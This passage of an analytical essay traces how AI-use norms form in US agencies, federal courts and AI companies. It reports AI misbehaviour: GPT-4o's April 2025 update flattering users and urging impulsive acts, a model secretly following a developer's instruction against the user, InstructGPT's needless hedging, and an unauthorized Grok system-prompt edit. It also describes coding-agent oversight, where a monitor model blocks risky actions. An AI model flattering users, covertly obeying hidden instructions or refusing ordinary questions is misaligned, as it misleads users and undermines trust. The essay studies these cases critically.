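| April 2025 | OMB replaces both of its memos after a change of president, and requires every agency to have a generative AI policy |

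Eleven of the 12 agencies told GAO that they had specific guidelines on appropriate use; the exception was the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings and purchasing, let staff put only public information into commercial tools. The Department of Veterans Affairs barred sensitive data from public chatbots. Most of these agencies therefore already had the guidelines that the 2025 memo asked for.

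Headquarters appears to have adopted local practice, but the evidence mostly shows only that local practice came first. Headquarters also influenced the agencies, which told GAO that they had used the 2024 memo and an earlier presidential order in preparing their own guidelines. The requirement to list AI uses began with a presidential order in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The 2025 memo orders each agency to set safeguards for generative AI but leaves most of their content to the agency. That discretion may be the agencies' clearest effect on the memo, and it suits agencies that have already written safeguards.

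Officials at ten of the twelve agencies said that existing federal policies, such as those on privacy and purchasing, might not account for generative AI or could hinder its adoption. Officials at six said they struggled to keep their own use policies current.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump created in January 2025, placed small groups, often of software engineers, inside agencies. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that one of these engineers, Sahil Lavingia, had written a program at the Department of Veterans Affairs that used a language model to decide which contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. The program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also got many contracts' values wrong, putting some at $34 million when they were worth as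 little as $35,000. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend simply doing what the program advised.

DOGE's authority came from the president, so it was a poor example of a subunit acting before headquarters had noticed. In that respect it resembled Schriever's missile office more than a team of social workers. But it did improvise its working standards, such as how much of a contract's text to give the AI model for its assessment.

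The April 2025 memo would limit some programs of this kind. Before using AI in a "high-impact" way, such as one that affects people's access to certain services, an agency must assess the effects and apply minimum safeguards, or publish a summary of any waiver. It is debatable whether a list of contracts to cancel counts as high-impact, since a person still makes the decision, but some of the contracts paid for services to veterans. There is no good evidence that DOGE's program prompted the safeguards, which continue a series of federal risk rules that began before DOGE.

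### Judges' chambers

A federal judge's chambers may consist of the judge, a few law clerks and an intern. In the summer of 2025, two judges withdrew orders after litigants pointed out errors. The orders misquoted state law, named people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, had written to both judges to ask for an explanation.

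Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the case file. The court then published an early draft that had skipped the usual review by several lawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, attributed errors in a securities case to a law school intern's use of AI and the draft's release to human error, Reuters (2025) reported.

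Neals also told Grassley that his chambers had already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. He had since put the rule in writing. His case is therefore another example of an ignored rule, though an intern may not take an unwritten rule very seriously. Both judges tightened their review procedures, clearly in response to the errors.

The courts' national guidance is harder to trace to the same mistakes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, sent interim guidance to all of them on 31 July, within weeks of the withdrawn orders. But it had set up its AI task force earlier that year and had been warning courts about the risks since 2024. The mistakes may have added urgency to work already under way.

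The guidance cautions judges against handing decisions to AI and recommends that users check all AI output and consider whether to disclose that they used AI. Unlike a central policy, these suggestions are not binding. The guidance encourages courts to define which tasks people may use "locally approved AI tools" for, and the task force has considered a website where courts could share their local rules and uses of AI. A central office with little power over how judges write opinions is thus trying to spread good local practice without ordering it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the courts declined to release the guidance, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare it with what chambers do.

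Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, uses AI for routine tasks and for first drafts of some orders, and has written her own guidelines for her chambers that aim to protect private information. She told Bloomberg Government that other judges may not realize that many of their temporary staff learned to write with generative AI, used it in law school, and may arrive "thinking that's fine".

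## Practices set by teams inside AI companies

The law graduates who arrive in Judge Goddard's chambers learned to write with commercial chatbots. In the early years, a small group of researchers had often decided in advance how those chatbots would handle a doubtful fact, a dangerous request or a user seeking praise. They did this through the instructions they gave to the people who rated the chatbots' answers.

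AI companies divide the work among teams, and each team can settle certain matters by default if nobody above it has decided them.

| Team | What it does | What it can settle by default |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains a model to predict text, much of it from the internet | Which text the model learns from |
| Post-training | Turns that model into an assistant, using sample answers and ratings | Which answers earn a reward |
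| Product | Runs the app and tries new versions on users | Which figures count as success, and so what ships |
| Safety | Tests models for dangerous behaviour | Which test results are bad enough to stop a release |
| Policy | Writes limits on what the model and its users may do | How to judge borderline cases |

Any team that uses AI agents for its own work decides how much an agent may do before a person checks the result. The boundaries between teams vary by company, and leaders can overrule any team. Choices in post-training and product are the easiest to trace because users notice the effects within days.

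### Instructions for OpenAI's first raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI to write sample answers and rank the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

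The reward model gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents the chance that a rater would prefer the higher one:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Suppose raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one in 73 of every 100 comparisons. The cautious answer then scores about one point higher. Training pushes the assistant toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior, but OpenAI gave that penalty a weight of only 0.02. If training ran to its mathematical end point, an assistant that had been cautious in one answer in a hundred would be cautious in practically all of them. Real training stops well short of that but pushes in the same direction, so a mild preference among raters can become a fixed habit of the product.

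InstructGPT hedged too much. When someone asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. The researchers suspected that their instructions partly caused this, since they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about what one does not know. They had not tested this by comparing different sets of instructions.

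The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, revised them when they proved confusing, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the raters and of the customers whose prompts they used. The raters also had some influence, and agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. But a reward model trained on four-fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the rest almost as well as those of the raters it was trained on (69.6 per cent against 72.4). The instructions and whatever else the raters had in common therefore probably mattered more than their individual differences.

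During InstructGPT's training, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because the researchers cared more about those. The researchers explained that training the model to refuse requests would involve difficult design decisions, which they left for later. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when doing so could lead to harm.

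### The Model Spec

In response to complaints of political bias after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI published some of its instructions to raters. According to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company told raters not to favour any political group. By then it was holding weekly meetings with raters to answer questions and clarify its guidance, and it promised clearer instructions based on what it had learned from the launch.

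In May 2024 OpenAI published a general statement of how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes it as a first draft that combined documents already in use at the company, its experience of designing model behaviour, and newer work. Researchers and raters were to use it as a guideline. Some of the earlier instructions are recognizable in the draft.

| Earlier guidance to raters | Model Spec, May 2024 |
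|---|---|
| Reward humility about what one does not know (2022) | A default: express uncertainty |
| Avoid taking a position on controversial topics (2023) | Defaults: assume an objective point of view, and do not try to change anyone's mind |
| During training, put helpfulness above truth and harmlessness (2022) | Replaced: rules on law, privacy and dangerous information limit what the model does for users |

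The resemblance doesn't prove that the old instructions caused the new rules, since a company with no earlier instructions might also want an assistant that admits uncertainty.

OpenAI's Model Spec began with Joanne Jang, then head of the company's model behaviour team, and John Schulman, a co-founder. Jason Wolfe, a researcher who joined them soon afterwards, described its origins in the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026). He had argued in his job interview that models should one day learn from something like an employee handbook. Raters' rankings worked well, he said, but nobody could easily tell from the data what they were teaching, and a company that changed its mind might have to collect the data again. Tens of thousands of stored rankings can thus lock in an early judgment about good answers. A written rule is much easier to change, although someone still has to train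 the model to follow it.

Written rules often follow practice. Wolfe said that staff frequently change how they train the models and then make sure that the Model Spec reflects what they intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes much of the writing as "translation" of existing work into something simpler and more consistent. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and representatives of many departments approve the final version. The Model Spec usually describes behavior no more than three months ahead of what the models already do, which leaves little room for rules that no team has tried to put into practice.

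But OpenAI also uses the document to correct its models. An early version strongly protected the confidentiality of instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI found in controlled tests that a model might secretly follow a developer's instruction that conflicted with the user's. It revised the Spec so that honesty now ranks above confidentiality. In this case, the central rule came first and contributed to the bad practice.

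Outsiders also had an influence. *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a commentary in the AI training newsletter Interconnects, points out that publishing the Spec reduces OpenAI's legal and regulatory risk, because courts and regulators often care about what a company intended. Answering raters in chat rooms would not have reduced that risk.

### The update that flattered users

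On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

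OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In a made-up example, the main signal scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 40 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.72, but at 60 per cent the flattering answer does, at 0.78 to 0.70. A team could raise the weight several times without changing which answer scores higher, until one more small increase reversed the result.

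Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of everyone else, and the group liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and its researchers on emotional reliance were not yet part of the release process. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the users' approval and released the update.

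OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but nobody measured whether the model complied during the release process. One decision is not enough to prove a de facto norm that good metrics outweigh a tester's doubts. But OpenAI later promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, which suggests that it had counted for less.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users, rather than harm to people seeking reassurance. This fits well with White's theory that a group's past work limits the problems it considers, although any company might lack a test for a problem it had only begun to study.

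Under OpenAI's new rules, problems of personality, reliability or deception can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also added tests for flattery. In March 2026 it published tests meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible, and reported that newer models complied better. It acknowledged that part of the improvement came from judging older models by more recent rules.

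### Who could change Grok's instructions

OpenAI could alter ChatGPT on a Sunday night because it used the system prompt, a text that the company places in front of every conversation. The system prompt is easy to edit, and changes take effect immediately. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, this allowed one unauthorized edit to change the public behaviour of its chatbot, Grok.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone modified the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to people on X. According to xAI's statement, printed in VentureBeat, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

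xAI already required a review of prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. The case is therefore closer to an ignored rule than to a missing one. It was also the second in three months. In February, Grok had briefly excluded sources that said Musk and President Trump were spreading misinformation, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Two incidents show that the review was easy to avoid. They don't establish that staff regarded avoiding it as normal.

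After the May incident, xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also published its prompts on GitHub. Newsday quoted one of the instructions, "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Anyone can now read and criticize such instructions, but the published text doesn't show who approved them or what Grok learned in training.

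The company's explanation also leaves the motive open. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often posted about the treatment of white people there. The person who changed the prompt may have been defying the company's leadership or trying to please it.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to judge which chatbot answers were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI products. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' republication of the Reuters story, reports that the standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to invent damaging falsehoods about real people if it added a disclaimer.

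The document set outer limits and warned that an acceptable answer was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A contractor can easily lose that distinction when marking hundreds of answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with no reason to record that an acceptable one was still a bad idea.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibited sexualized content about minors. If Stone was right, Meta had two sets of rules, and the people training the chatbot were using the more permissive one, whose worked examples were, for them, the policy in Lipsky's sense.

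However, these standards can hardly be called a local practice, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. These departments either didn't notice what was in the long document or noticed and accepted it.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to court documents released in January 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The documents come from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff, according to the filing as quoted by DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*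 reports that Zuckerberg opposed both explicit conversations with minors and parental controls. In one message, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted.

Stone denied the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*, and a plaintiff naturally chooses the messages that help its case. If the state's account is right, a product group with the chief executive's backing prevailed over the staff who knew most about the danger and set the norm. In that case, the group resembled the protected missile offices more than a squadron experimenting on its own.

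### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that reads a company's software, edits files and runs commands until it has finished a task. Staff at AI companies were among the first to use these agents because they built them. Anthropic's engineers, for example, used the company's agent, Claude Code, before its public release in February 2025. By default it asks for permission before it edits a file or runs most commands, but users can approve whole categories of action in advance or switch the requests off, so each engineer has to decide how much to allow.

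In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of its own staff, based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and records of Claude Code use. Over six months, the longest run of actions that the agent typically took without a person stepping in had grown from about 10 to 21. Still, more than half of the staff said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. Staff tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check or did not matter much, and a local practice was forming as they learned from experience how far to trust the agent.

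Data that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggest a similar drift among Claude Code users in general. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. In the terms of the weapons debate, they had moved from being in the loop, approving each action, to being on the loop, monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The more frequent interruptions could reflect attentive supervision, or longer tasks that gave the agent more chances to go wrong.

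In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. This does not prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. The company introduced a mode in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers risky, giving users who were tired of approving requests an alternative to switching them off. It thus replaced the widespread habit of letting the agent act without asking with a supervised version.

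OpenAI also added principles on autonomy to its Model Spec as it started deploying agents, according to Wolfe. Under the Spec, models should now prefer reversible actions, act in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises. These rules cover how agents behave, but a company still has to decide what access to give them and who monitors them. OpenAI's central monitoring did not at first cover all of its training runs, and the company has since extended it.

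Review standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. If a team spends 20 hours a week reviewing 40 code changes, each change gets half an hour. If AI agents double the number of changes and nobody adds reviewers, each gets 15 minutes, and new members will learn that this is how long a review takes. By the time the company writes a rule on reviewing AI-written code, managers may have built their schedules around that pace.

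### Staff who have to persuade product teams

"Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and harm. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of the people who do this work. More than 120 of the studies report that companies gave responsible AI less priority than developing and releasing products.

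Responsible-AI staff often have to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams, which can leave time for only a superficial bias check. Leaders frequently push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Staff respond by collecting arguments that a product manager will accept, such as the risk of a fine or damage to the brand, but a team that must persuade its colleagues again for every release depends on their goodwill. In two of the studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

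The position of these teams has improved. Studies from before 2023 describe individual advocates who found bias by chance or began informal checks after "water cooler conversations". Some organizations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. More recent studies describe specialized jobs, established test procedures and oversight committees. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

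Much of the pressure behind this apparent shift from local practice to central policy came from outside the companies. European practitioners often traced their awareness of these issues to the EU's data protection law, and staff in many countries used existing or expected regulation to win support. Teams also adapt common rules. In one study, data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist to fit their own work, so each team ended up with its own version.

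Most of this research is about people who already care about responsible AI. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) instead studies "non-champions", employees who run into responsible AI problems in their ordinary jobs but don't especially want to lead work on them. It is unclear whether the support that helps champions would also help non-champions. A norm of checking for harm depends mainly on this larger group, because these are the colleagues new engineers watch.

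Interviews are the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore a good source on what frustrates staff but a poor one on how often product teams ignore them. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues. The participants also come from banks, hospital suppliers and small start-ups as well as large AI developers, and start-ups find it hardest to spare anyone for the work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field from inside a company that employs responsible AI staff.

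### Do founders and safety frameworks set the norms instead?

Company leaders appear in nearly all of these cases. A co-founder helped start the Model Spec. Zuckerberg reportedly decided who could use Meta's AI companions. Musk's opinions were well known at xAI, whether or not he was involved in the changes to Grok. Pierson expected firms to be less prone to lock-in than governments, and a founder who controls a company can, for example, quickly reverse a team's practice.

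Published safety frameworks are a second reason to doubt that teams set the norms. In these documents, a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping make biological weapons, and the safeguards it will require if a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, five months before its Model Spec, so it had a written policy on catastrophic risk before it published one on whether a chatbot should flatter people.

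That order helps explain the events of April 2025. Tests for severe harm were an established part of the release process, and a model had to go through them regardless of its A/B test results. Flattery was outside the framework, so the people running the release had to weigh it themselves, and their working habits decided the outcome.

Even on the subjects a framework covers, someone still has to choose the test questions, decide how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and judge whether a borderline score is a pass. A company's leaders are unlikely to settle these details themselves, and whoever drafts the next version of the framework will probably start from the tests the safety team already knows how to run.

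The founders' view is strongest on decisions that are few, visible and expensive, such as whether to offer AI companions to teenagers, and much weaker on the thousands of small judgments in the instructions given to raters. Nobody has suggested that a founder decided how cautiously InstructGPT should answer a question about pumpkins. The instruction on helpfulness is a harder case because it shaped how the model treated dangerous requests. The researchers presented it as a choice about training, but a leader who had understood it as a choice about the company's conduct might have wanted a say.

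### How far the military comparison holds

AI companies are far smaller than armed forces, and their leaders are closer to the work. Schulman helped write the Model Spec, whereas Eisenhower learned what Strategic Air Command had planned from a briefing. Being closer to the work ought to make it easier for leaders to find out about a bad practice, but OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts about the flattering update and released it anyway.

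Staff at an AI company also build the tool they use, so the habits of a few hundred colleagues can influence the settings that customers get. An engineer at Anthropic who is tired of permission requests, for example, works for the company that decides how often they appear. Patriot crews, by contrast, could do little about the automatic mode that a manufacturer had designed.

AI companies' releases take weeks or months instead of years. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the worst one lasted less than a week, while American nuclear planners left fire damage out of their calculations for decades. At the companies' speed, contracts, careers and equipment have less time to build up around a practice and make it hard to remove. The companies also have less time to examine each change, and a mistake reaches hundreds of millions of people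 before anyone outside the company can object.

Lock-in is still possible because stored rankings are expensive to collect again, and staff whose performance targets depend on a particular test have a reason to keep it. Some practices also spread between companies. The InstructGPT researchers judged answers by whether they were helpful, honest and harmless, criteria they took from a 2021 Anthropic paper. AI researchers can pick up a competitor's standard by reading about it, whereas Langley's methods travelled with its pilots and deck crews.

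The most serious difference is the quality of the evidence. Historians of the first nuclear war plan can read Burke's notes of his meeting with Eisenhower and Kistiakowsky's report to the president. For AI companies, most of the detailed accounts come from the companies themselves, often when explaining a failure. OpenAI's account of the flattering update is unusually frank, but it uses "we" throughout, so outsiders cannot tell whether a product manager, a research lead or an executive decided to release it.

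The Meta case may eventually produce better records. In August 2025 Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the company to ask who had approved its chatbot standards and how long they had been in effect. He demanded every draft, marked-up revision and final version by 19 September (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). A historian could use these documents to check whether the passage about children began as a contractor's question, a product team's request or an order from senior management.
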